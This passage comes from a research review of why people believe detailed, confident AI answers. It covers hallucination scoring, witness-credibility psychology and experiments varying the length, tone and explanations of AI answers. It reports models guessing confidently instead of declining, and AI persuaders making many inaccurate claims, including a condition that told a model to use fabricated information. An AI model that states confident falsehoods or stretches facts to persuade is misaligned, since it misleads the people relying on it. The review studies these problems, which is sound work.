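| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Without the safeguard, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked last of the four by accuracy but second with a one-point penalty, because it declined far more often than the others.

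Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt made the models decline more often, but they still guessed too much. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to decline every question.

This supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage caution, but it doesn't show how much those scores have shaped the models people use. OpenAI, which has employed three of the paper's four authors, acknowledges that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. Their effect is indirect, because developers choose training methods and models partly by their test scores. Measuring this effect would require training otherwise identical models towards different scoring rules, which neither paper does.

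GPT-5-mini's results are also hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the argument. The model declined to answer more than half the questions, even though the popular tests still gave no credit for declining. Developers can evidently train a model to guess less before the tests change.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question, either. An invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented load limit for a lift, and users rarely say how sure they need a model to be. Declining to answer also withholds some right answers. The safeguard removed 13 of the 49 that Grok 4 gave per hundred questions. Kalai and colleagues concede that scoring every answer as right, wrong or declined is crude, since a model could also leave out a doubtful detail, ask a question or say that it is guessing.

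## Why readers take detail and assurance as signs of accuracy

A model that guesses writes its wrong answers in the same detailed, confident prose as its right ones. This does more harm if readers treat that detail and confidence as evidence of accuracy. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why readers might do this, mostly from research on human speakers. The table lists five, each with a prediction that helps distinguish it from the others.

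| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Readers use length as a shortcut | Padding persuades about as well as facts do, but mainly people who know or care little about the subject |
| Details make a story seem more probable | Details that fit the story raise belief and odd ones do not, whoever supplies them |
| Detail suggests a good memory or real knowledge | Details about a side issue raise belief in the main claim, even if they are odd |
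| Exact numbers suggest certainty | "68%" persuades more than "about 70%", though it is no longer |
| People expect speakers to have grounds for what they say | Assurance persuades until the speaker turns out to have lacked grounds, and then counts against them |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The long methotrexate answer contains a plausible story about the kidneys, a named guideline, an exact percentage and no hedging, so a reader's belief in it would be consistent with all five.

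### Length as a shortcut

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Petty (2020) describes a theory of persuasion he developed with John Cacioppo. People think harder about a message when it affects them, when they know the subject and when nothing distracts them. When they think less, they may just count the points in its favour. In an experiment published in 1984, Petty and Cacioppo gave students arguments about a proposal to raise tuition fees at their own university or a distant one. Each student read three strong arguments, three weak ones or all six. Students whose own fees were at stake judged the arguments by their quality, while the others relied on how many there were.

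Six arguments also contain more information than three. *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) kept the number of arguments at three and varied their length. The researchers asked 120 students to list what they knew about protecting the environment and what they had done about it, then sorted the students into three groups by how much they listed. A week or two later, each student read an interview with someone who did not much favour environmental protection. The long version had about twice as many words as the short one and more detail, but essentially the same information.

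The long version moved opinions about 1.5 points further on a 15-point scale among students who had listed the least, but only about 0.1 points further among those who had listed the most. Like the others, the less knowledgeable students rated weak arguments as much less valid than strong ones, but the weak arguments moved them at least as far as the strong ones did. They were apparently swayed by length even though they could recognise a poor argument.

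The evidence for this shortcut is mixed. Wood and colleagues had only 8 to 14 students per condition, and the difference between the knowledge groups was not itself statistically significant. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* compared nine arguments with three and found that the number made no difference to either involved or uninvolved students. The involved students were voting on their own exam questions, and mentioning an exam may have made both groups read carefully.

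A long answer can persuade readers even when the stakes are high, because caring about a subject doesn't give them the knowledge to judge the answer. A patient newly prescribed methotrexate may read every word of an answer about the drug and still have nothing to compare it with.

### Details that fit the story

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability (list reproduced in Rapaport, 2007, *Introduction to Cognitive Science*). One said that Linda is a bank teller, and another that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first. Yet between 80% and 90%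 of participants ranked it higher. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability by resemblance, and that a feminist bank teller resembles the description of Linda better than a bank teller does.

One objection is that people who see both statements may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. In *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, Collins quotes an account of a version of the experiment that avoids this problem by showing each participant only one of the two statements. Participants ranked five statements, with 1 as the most probable, and the feminist bank teller had an average rank of 3.3, compared with 4.4 for the plain bank teller. Readers of a chatbot's answer are in a similar position, since they rarely see a shorter version beside it.

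In the methotrexate answer, this explanation applies best to the sentence about the kidneys, because taking the drug daily seems to make sense if it leaves the body within 24 hours. The explanation applies less well to the percentage, because 68% fits the story no better than 57% would.

### Trivial details in witness testimony

Detail can also change what people think of the speaker. Someone who remembers small things may seem likely to remember important ones too. Bell and Loftus tested this in 1989 in two experiments with students acting as jurors. Cutler and Penrod (1995) describe the experiments in *Mistaken identification*.

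In the first experiment, 302 students read a summary of a criminal trial with one eyewitness for the prosecution and one for the defence. A witness said either that a boy had bought "a few store items" or, in the detailed versions, that he had bought a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi. Bell and Loftus varied the level of detail separately for each witness, as well as whether the detail concerned the culprit or someone else.

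When the prosecution witness gave details, 33% of jurors voted to convict, compared with 21% when she was vague. Details from the defence witness lowered convictions from 31% to 23%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Whether the details concerned the culprit made no significant difference. Jurors also tended to think that detailed witnesses remembered the culprit's face better, though remembering a can of Diet Pepsi is little evidence of remembering a face.

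In the second experiment, with 122 students, the prosecution witness was always vague. In half the versions, a lawyer also asked her about the items and she could not remember them. The table shows the share of jurors who voted to convict.

| Prosecution witness | Defence witness detailed | Defence witness vague |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked about the items | 31% | 25% |
| Asked, but could not remember them | 6% | 47% |

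The first-row difference is not statistically significant. The second-row difference is very large, but with about 30 jurors per group, it amounts to roughly two convictions against 14. Bell concludes in *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* that jurors were comparing the witnesses' memories. Details mattered most when jurors saw the other witness fail to provide them.

A later experiment helps distinguish this explanation from the one based on Linda. In *Effects of Detail in Eyewitness Testimony on Decisions by Mock Jurors*, Heath, Grannemann and colleagues (1997) had 283 students read about a convenience store robbery. Depending on the version, one witness mentioned items typical of such a store, unusual items or no items. Both typical and unusual details improved ratings of the witness when the opposing witness gave no details. The unusual items should not have helped if fitting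 the story were all that mattered.

Bell notes that four later studies found no significant effect of trivial details on how honest people seemed. But a patient could easily end up in a situation like the second experiment by asking a doctor about a trial the doctor can't recall, then asking a chatbot that promptly names one.

Memory for peripheral details was a poor guide to whether a witness had identified the right person, even among human witnesses. Wells and Leippe (1981) staged a theft, asked witnesses to pick out the thief from photographs, and filmed the cross-examinations of 48 who picked someone. In some, the lawyer pointed out the witness's mistakes about peripheral details. Ninety-six students then judged whether each witness had chosen the right person.

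| Cross-examination | Right witnesses believed | Wrong witnesses believed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes not pointed out | 75% | 71% |
| Mistakes pointed out | 38% | 58% |

The students could barely tell right witnesses from wrong ones to begin with. Hearing about the witnesses' mistakes made them less trusting overall and led them to believe the wrong witnesses more often than the right ones. Witnesses with a poorer memory for peripheral details were slightly more likely to have identified the thief. A reader who rejects a correct dose because the answer gives the wrong year for a trial would be making the same kind of error.

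### Exact numbers and assured wording

Even one precise number can make an adviser seem more certain. In research by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, people playing a pricing game saw audience members' suggestions, such as "$60" or "$63", then chose who would advise them in later rounds. They preferred advisers who gave more precise estimates, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* attributes this to people inferring confidence from precision. Length cannot explain the preference, since "$63" is no longer than "$60".

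Expressed confidence has a similar effect. Cutler, Penrod and their colleagues showed a filmed robbery trial to 321 students and 129 former jurors, varying ten aspects of the evidence, such as whether the robber wore a hat and how fairly the police had run the line-up. When the victim said she was 100% sure of her identification, 67% of participants voted to convict, compared with 60% when she said she was 80% sure. Her confidence was the only aspect that had a significant and appreciable overall effect.

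Confidence can also stop people from using better evidence. Lindsay, Wells and Rumpel (1981) staged thefts under poor, moderate and good viewing conditions. Of the witnesses who chose someone, 33%, 50% and 74% were right. Students took some account of the conditions when judging hesitant witnesses, believing 47%, 54% and 76% of them, but they believed 76% to 78% of confident witnesses under all three conditions.

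Speakers can also easily become more confident without becoming more accurate. After witnesses had identified someone, Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay (1981) told some of them to prepare for a hostile cross-examination. Among witnesses who had picked an innocent person, average confidence rose from 3.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale, and the share whom jurors believed rose from 44% to 73%. Witnesses who had picked the right person were already fairly confident and changed much less. The study had only 38 witnesses, but Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how the same thing can happen in real cases. An officer tells a hesitant witness that the choice was right, and by the time of the trial the witness is sure. Preference training can similarly make a model's answers sound surer without teaching the model anything new about the question.

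### When a confident speaker makes a mistake

Confidence can also damage a speaker's credibility. In one of two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), 103 people compared a confident and an unsure witness who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. They then found the unsure witness more credible, The Psychologist reports.

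Listeners expect speakers to have evidence for what they say, which can explain this reversal in a way that length alone can't. The philosopher Paul Grice counted this among the ordinary rules of conversation: people should not say things for which they lack adequate evidence. A listener who assumes that a speaker follows this rule can treat a confident statement as well supported. An error suggests that the speaker broke the rule if it was stated with confidence, but not if it was stated with doubt. In later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people rely on confidence when they know nothing else about a speaker, but override it once they have seen how well that speaker's confidence matches the facts. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that adults discredited poorly calibrated speakers, but children of five and six did not.

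Some adults are wary of confidence from the start. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that people who did well on a test of reflective thinking tended to read high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seemed to justify it. When advisers made several forecasts, people also took variation in the advisers' confidence as a sign of expertise. An AI system that sounds equally sure of everything gives readers no such variation to judge by.

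A confident source loses credibility for its errors only if somebody notices them. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and a user checks one answer in 20, chosen at random. In every 200 answers, the user will find, on average, only one of the 20 errors, so the chatbot will keep nearly all the credibility it gains from its confident tone. A person who gave the same advice to colleagues might lose their trust sooner, because the colleagues could tell each other about the errors they found.

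Even errors that users notice may have less effect than errors did in the witness experiment, where people could turn to another witness. The students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues had no second adviser, and most of them followed the AI assistant again after it had repeatedly misled them.

### Are these shortcuts reasonable?

The usual defence of trusting detail and assurance is that it works well with people. Detail is often hard for a liar to fake, and exact figures tend to come from people who know more. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that precision added information beyond people's stated confidence. Loftus (2010), in *What can a perception–memory expert tell a jury?*, notes that high confidence usually predicts high accuracy in everyday life.

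People also tend to speak up when they have good evidence. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) studied pairs in which one member had stronger evidence. That member typically suggested an answer first, which may itself have persuaded the partner. Following the more confident person saves a lot of discussion when both people benefit from a right answer and confidence usually reflects knowledge.

This is a good reason to trust confident people in general, but the witness studies show its limits. The risks of inventing details mainly discourage lying. A mistaken eyewitness who remembers the Diet Pepsi is reporting a true detail, but it has little to do with whether the witness identified the right face.

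The case for trusting detail and assurance is even weaker with language models, which can write a false detail as easily as a true one. Someone using a chatbot for the first time has no way to know this and might reasonably treat it like a person, but anyone who has seen it invent a guideline in the same assured tone has good reason to stop trusting it that way.

### Evidence from AI text

Researchers, including Steyvers and colleagues, have varied length and expressed confidence more directly than other features of AI answers. Such experiments can show that a feature changes belief without showing why. A longer answer might persuade readers because they use length as a shortcut or because they take it as a sign of knowledge. In the study by Wen and colleagues, invented statistics misled an evaluator, perhaps because they were exact or because they seemed relevant.

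The other studies did not use AI text. The Linda result probably applies to AI answers most easily, because participants ranked statements and had no speaker to judge. The inference from detail to memory is harder to apply, because readers may not think of a chatbot as remembering anything, or they may assume that it has looked the facts up, which could make them trust its details even more.

Detail may persuade readers by making the speaker seem knowledgeable or by making the story more plausible. To find out which, researchers could show people identical answers labelled as coming from either a chatbot or a doctor. The label should change the effect of detail much more if detail works by making the speaker seem knowledgeable. Researchers could also test the effect of exact numbers by replacing "68%" with "about 70%", and the effect of length by replacing the facts with equally long praise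 for the question.

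## Experiments that varied length, detail and tone

Research on witnesses and on stories like Linda's suggests that long, assured answers will convince people. Experiments with AI text can test this directly, but only some included wrong answers. The others can show that detail persuades people, but not that it makes errors harder to spot.

### Longer answers and confidence

Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to read an AI model's answers to 40 questions and estimate the probability that each was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional difficulty, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers picked questions on which the models' own confidence ranged from low to high, so wrong answers were common. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its questions right, PaLM 2 got 50% and GPT-4o mini got 63%.

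In the first experiment, 122 participants read explanations in the models' default style and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models, where guessing would score 0.5. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did hardly better than the rest (0.60 against 0.58 for GPT-3.5's answers).

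The other 179 participants read answers in nine styles, one for each combination of length and expressed confidence. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, its short explanations 34, and its statements without reasons nine. Each question appeared about equally often in every style, so easier questions could not make one style look better than another.

Participants were more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and more confident in short ones than in bare statements. The results were 25 times more probable if confidence differed between long and short explanations than if it did not (a Bayes factor of 25). For short explanations against bare statements, the Bayes factor was over 100. The comparison between long and short explanations is the better test of length, because both versions gave reasons.

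The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the Bayes factor favoured no difference by about four to one. Longer explanations raised confidence, and if they had done so only for right answers, the AUC would have gone up. People must therefore have become more confident in wrong answers too.

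Both figures are lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 of the first experiment, probably because the researchers attached "I am sure" and "I am not sure" to answers regardless of whether the model was confident or correct. Trusting those phrases therefore did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

Participants had more confidence in answers worded "I am sure" than in those worded "I am somewhat sure", and least in those worded "I am not sure", with Bayes factors above 100 for every model. But the answers also differed in content. To get a hesitant answer, the researchers told the model to explain why it was not sure, and it sometimes gave reasons against its own answer. One short explanation about two colliding carts cast doubt on option A, the model's chosen answer, and then gave D as the correct answer, so any careful reader would doubt the model's choice whatever the tone.

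### Wording that follows the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then used ratings they had already collected to estimate what would happen if a model's wording did reflect its confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of "not sure" answers only where the model's probability was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" answers only where it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" answers only where it was above 75%. The table compares the selected ratings with those from the first experiment.

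| Model | Model's own AUC | Readers' AUC, default wording | Readers' AUC, matched wording | Readers' calibration error, default → matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 26.4 → 15.0 points |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 29.1 → 22.5 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 16.5 → 11.1 points |

Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap between readers and models in telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on these same ratings, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65 and the calibration error 20.3 points, still better than with default wording. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the model rewrote its default explanations to sound more or less sure,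 gave similar results. But no participant used a system whose wording reliably tracked its confidence, so the simulation can't show whether people would learn to rely on such wording or start to ignore it.

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. Participants who read GPT-3.5's answers got 51% right, compared with 52% for the model. Those who read PaLM 2's answers got 45% right, compared with 47% for the model. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Selecting the ratings with matched wording improved participants' judgement of the model but did not raise their own accuracy.

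This is less discouraging than it sounds, because participants could do little with their doubts. The experiment gave no credit for checking or for declining to answer. Suppose a hesitant explanation convinces someone that option A has only a 40% chance of being right. The other three options share the remaining 60%, or 20% each on average, so A is still the best guess for anyone who knows nothing about the subject. A patient who doubts a dose can instead ask a pharmacist before taking it.

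The models are also old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and current models get far more exam questions right, so readers who trusted them just as much would be less overconfident, though not necessarily better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The effect of length may have changed less, because it depends more on readers than on models. But current models also write differently, and their errors may be harder or easier to notice.

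### More facts and three tones of voice

A longer explanation may contain more facts or just more words. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the factual content. They asked 304 people in the United States to judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. Participants used a slider from 0% to 100% to rate how far they believed or agreed with each one, before and after reading an AI response. They could not choose 50%, so they had to take a side.

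The low-detail responses contained one key fact, one source and at most one statistic. The high-detail responses contained at least two of each. Both came in three tones. The hedged version used words such as "might", the emphatic version used words such as "undoubtedly", and the neutral version used neither. For example, a hedged low-detail response about where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place said that the location might be Rio de Janeiro and cited an encyclopedia.

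Detail made people more likely to change sides, multiplying the odds by about 2.4 after adjustment for how strongly they had believed the claim and whether they thought the AI agreed with them. For someone with a 30% chance of switching after a low-detail response, that would mean a chance of about 51% after a high-detail one. The figure strictly applies only to hedged responses because of how the researchers set up their statistical model, but they found no significant evidence that the effect of detail depended on tone. Participants also felt slightly more influenced by the detailed responses, by about 3 points on a 100-point scale.

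Neutral wording was the most persuasive of the three tones. The table shows how far participants' beliefs moved towards the AI's position and how much influence they thought the AI had. For belief change, a move from certain disbelief to certain belief is 100 points.

| Tone | Average movement towards the AI | Influence reported by participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 57 out of 100 |
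| Neutral | 15.6 points | 63 out of 100 |
| Emphatic | 13.2 points | 62 out of 100 |

Neutral responses also caused more changes of side than hedged ones, but emphatic responses did not cause significantly more than hedged ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that overconfidence may put people off. Their tests support this only indirectly, because they compared each of the other tones with hedged wording, not neutral with emphatic. Two differences can be nearly the same size even when only one is statistically significant.

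This is compatible with the results of Steyvers and colleagues, whose participants trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", because "somewhat sure" is a mild hedge. The neutral responses here expressed no level of confidence. Both experiments found that hedging lowers belief. Wu and colleagues add that words like "undoubtedly" may be no more convincing than a plain statement. The model also rarely hedged unless they told it to, so its usual tone was close to its most persuasive one. The long methotrexate answer has this tone too.

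The AI was always right in the fact-checking task, although participants did not know this. After they read its responses, the share of claims on which they took the right side rose from 63% to 80%. The opinion task had no right answers. The experiment therefore shows that detail persuades, but it can't show that detail makes people less likely to notice errors, because it included no errors. People might have noticed something wrong with a detailed false response that they would have missed in a brief one.

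The experiment also can't separate the effects of different kinds of detail, because sources, facts and statistics increased together, and the responses presumably grew longer as well. The participants were fairly receptive to begin with, since 94% reported at least moderate trust in AI. The researchers also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. Because the AI was never wrong, this may have removed some of the people least willing to follow it.

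### Catching planted errors

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 problems adapted from a standard test of critical thinking to 24 professionals in fields such as finance, healthcare and technology. One problem asked whether a statement about free speech depended on a particular assumption. Each problem came with an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion written by GPT-5, and participants judged whether the response was correct. Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion to make it wrong but kept the original reasoning.

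The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words. The researchers divided them into short, medium and long groups and estimated how often people judged each kind correctly.

| Length | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | 95% interval for wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 25% | 13% to 42% |
| Medium | 81% | 54% | 36% to 71% |
| Long | 80% | 31% | 17% to 49% |

Participants would have caught half the errors by tossing a coin and none by accepting every answer. With short responses, they accepted 75% of the wrong answers and 72% of the right ones, so their judgements did not separate right from wrong. They did slightly better with long responses, accepting 69% of the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones. Only the group given medium-length responses showed a substantial difference, accepting 46% of the wrong answers and 81% of the right ones.

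There is only thin evidence for the researchers' cautious suggestion that medium-length answers are best. The intervals overlap, and only seven wrong answers were split among the three groups, so a single easy one could account for much of the result. The researchers also formed the groups after the model had written the responses, instead of writing each response at several lengths. A response may have been long because its problem was hard. Their analysis allowed for differences between problems but not between participants, so the intervals may be too narrow.

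The planted errors were also unusual in that the reasoning remained sound, so a longer response gave more evidence against its own conclusion. Several participants noticed the contradiction, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". But in the long methotrexate answer, the mechanism, the trial and the guideline all support the wrong dose. Careful reading can reveal a contradiction, but a reader needs outside knowledge to catch false claims that are consistent with each other.

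In one experiment on reasoning questions, Jones and colleagues had some participants discuss a question with the AI and showed others only a hint giving the AI's answer. The conversations were much more persuasive. Across the experiments, only participants who were already very confident in their own answers were persuaded more by an AI arguing for the truth than by one arguing for a falsehood. Correct hints had no such advantage over incorrect ones. A hint contains no argument to evaluate, so this is some evidence that a fuller argument helps people who have firm views to test it against. It did not help unsure participants, who have more reason to ask an AI.

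### Many claims and falling accuracy

In the largest experiments, AI models were prompted to change people's political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in the UK. They randomly assigned each persuading model one of eight prompts. One instructed it to focus on facts and evidence, others to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values, and a basic prompt only to be as persuasive as it could.

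The prompt that emphasised facts was the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Prompts that led to more fact-checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the strength of the link is very uncertain.

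Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. The table shows the share of claims that an AI fact-checker rated as more accurate than not. The AI fact-checker's ratings correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84).

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims with other prompts |
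|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

The number of false claims people read rose more than these percentages show, because the AI also made more claims. Ten claims at 78% accuracy would include about two false ones, while 25 claims at 62% accuracy would include nine or ten. The pattern was the same in the conditions the researchers expected to be most persuasive. There the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation and about 30% were inaccurate, which is between six and seven false claims. The averages were 5.6 claims and 16%, or about one false claim.

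Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have made the AI more persuasive. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not significantly change its persuasiveness, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the studies, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. False claims apparently worked about as well as true ones, and asking for more claims produced more of both.

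A model can remain persuasive without becoming less accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations made their claims about 5 points more accurate, with no significant change in persuasion. Choosing each reply with a reward model that predicted changes of opinion made the same models more persuasive but about 2 points less accurate.

The researchers controlled the prompts but not the number of claims in each reply. A prompt that asks for evidence may also change a reply's tone, structure and choice of arguments, and any of these could affect opinions. A political conversation also differs from a request for information. A chatbot told to win an argument may stretch the facts to do so, while a patient who asks about methotrexate hopes for a neutral answer.

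Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to controlling the amount of information. One of their studies limited an AI to replies about as long and as slow as those of champion debaters. Its replies shrank from an average of 294 words to 55, and its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The normal version moved opinions by about 14 points, and the limited version moved them 4.2 points less. Participants also rated the limited version's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it.

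Part of the loss may have come from the delay, since the limited AI took about 92 seconds to reply and the normal one less than a second. The number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words, which suggests that padding an answer would persuade people less than adding claims would. Assured language did not explain the AI's advantage over human persuaders. The AI used fewer emphatic words than they did, though also fewer hedges.

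The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. These results are the clearest evidence that readers fail to screen out false details in long exchanges, although the researchers did not assign true and false claims at random.

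An experiment on conspiracy theories suggests that cutting claims from an AI's answers may not make them much less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. With its usual instructions, the AI lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When told to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive, it wrote 588 words per conversation instead of about 1,226, made 18 claims instead of 26, and lowered belief by 13.8 points. The difference between the two results could easily be chance, but there was no sign that brevity weakened the effect. An AI told to avoid facts and reasoning lowered belief by only 3.8 points.

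These results can be reconciled. In the 2026 debating data, persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each extra claim adds less than the one before. If the whole loss of 4.2 points came from cutting 37 claims to 12, then cutting 26 to 18 should reduce persuasion by about 1.5 points, which is just within the range consistent with the conspiracy experiment. The comparison is rough because the topics and scales differ, but it suggests that removing a third of the claims from a long answer may do little to make its errors less convincing, while cutting many claims to very few could do more.

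### What each design can show

The right-hand column of this table lists the main things that each experiment leaves open.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Wrong information | What the design can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Length and expressed confidence, on the same questions | Wrong answers to about 37% to 50% of questions | Whether length raises confidence without improving discrimination | How people react to current models, or what they do when they can check an answer |
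| Wu and colleagues | Factual detail and tone | None in the fact-checking task | Whether detailed answers change more minds | Whether detail hides errors, or which kind of detail matters |
| Friedman and colleagues | Whether the conclusion was right; length varied by itself | Seven planted errors | How often 24 people caught a conclusion that contradicted its reasoning | Whether length caused the differences, or whether people catch errors that the reasoning supports |
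| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Prompts, models and training | 19% of claims overall | Whether prompts that ask for facts increase persuasion and reduce accuracy | Whether the number of claims caused the persuasion, or how people use answers to factual questions |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Length and speed of replies together | Varied widely between models | Whether limiting an AI's output makes it less persuasive | How much of the loss came from fewer claims and how much from slower replies |
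| Costello and colleagues | Length, use of facts and framing of the conversation | Not varied | Whether an AI needs facts to weaken a false belief | Whether brevity has a small effect, or whether it makes false answers less convincing |

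## Reasons and sources attached to wrong answers

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, and many link to sources. Reasons give readers more to check, which could help them catch errors, but reasons could also make errors easier to accept.

### Persuasive and informative explanations

An explanation is persuasive if people accept an answer more often when they see the explanation. It is informative if it raises acceptance of right answers more than it raises acceptance of wrong ones. These invented figures show the difference.

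| Answer shown with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| An explanation that is only persuasive | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| An informative explanation | 75% | 55% | 20 points |

The gap measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. When people can only accept or reject an answer, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the gap, so the persuasive explanation leaves it at 0.55 and the informative one raises it to 0.60. But people in this example also accept more wrong answers with the informative explanation than with none, so even an informative explanation might do more harm than good if a wrong answer could kill someone.

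### Explanations of hard factual questions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people in the United States eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Each participant saw four right and four wrong answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to three web pages, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

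| Answer shown with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67% | 78% | −11 points |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 5 points |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 3 points |

The gap starts out negative because people tend to get these questions wrong, so Theta's wrong answers seemed more plausible than its right ones.

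Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by about 5. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that explanations helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants rated how well the explanations justified the answers at 5.5 out of 7, whether the answers were right or wrong. Explanations also discouraged questions. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it came with one.

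Sources alone lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised acceptance of right ones. When an explanation accompanied the sources, acceptance of wrong answers was 77%.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the answer to the Brazil question was yes, but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so other differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

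Explanations can also increase reliance on AI when people get feedback on their decisions. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a class, or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants learned the correct answer after every decision. Those who saw neutral explanations followed the AI more often than those who saw only predictions, but their decisions were no more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The extremely persuasive style did not increase reliance further.

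*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for forecasts of a household's electricity use, but its judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so it is not evidence about human readers. Explanations raised the models' confidence without improving accuracy, and results with a placebo text suggested that the mere presence of text was responsible.

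### When readers cannot check the answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation among people who mostly could not solve the problems themselves. High-school graduates judged AI answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were wrong, and each correct judgement earned 25 cents. One group of 25 people saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 also saw one of these:

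- a reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards its answer
- a summary of that trace, similar to what many commercial chatbots display
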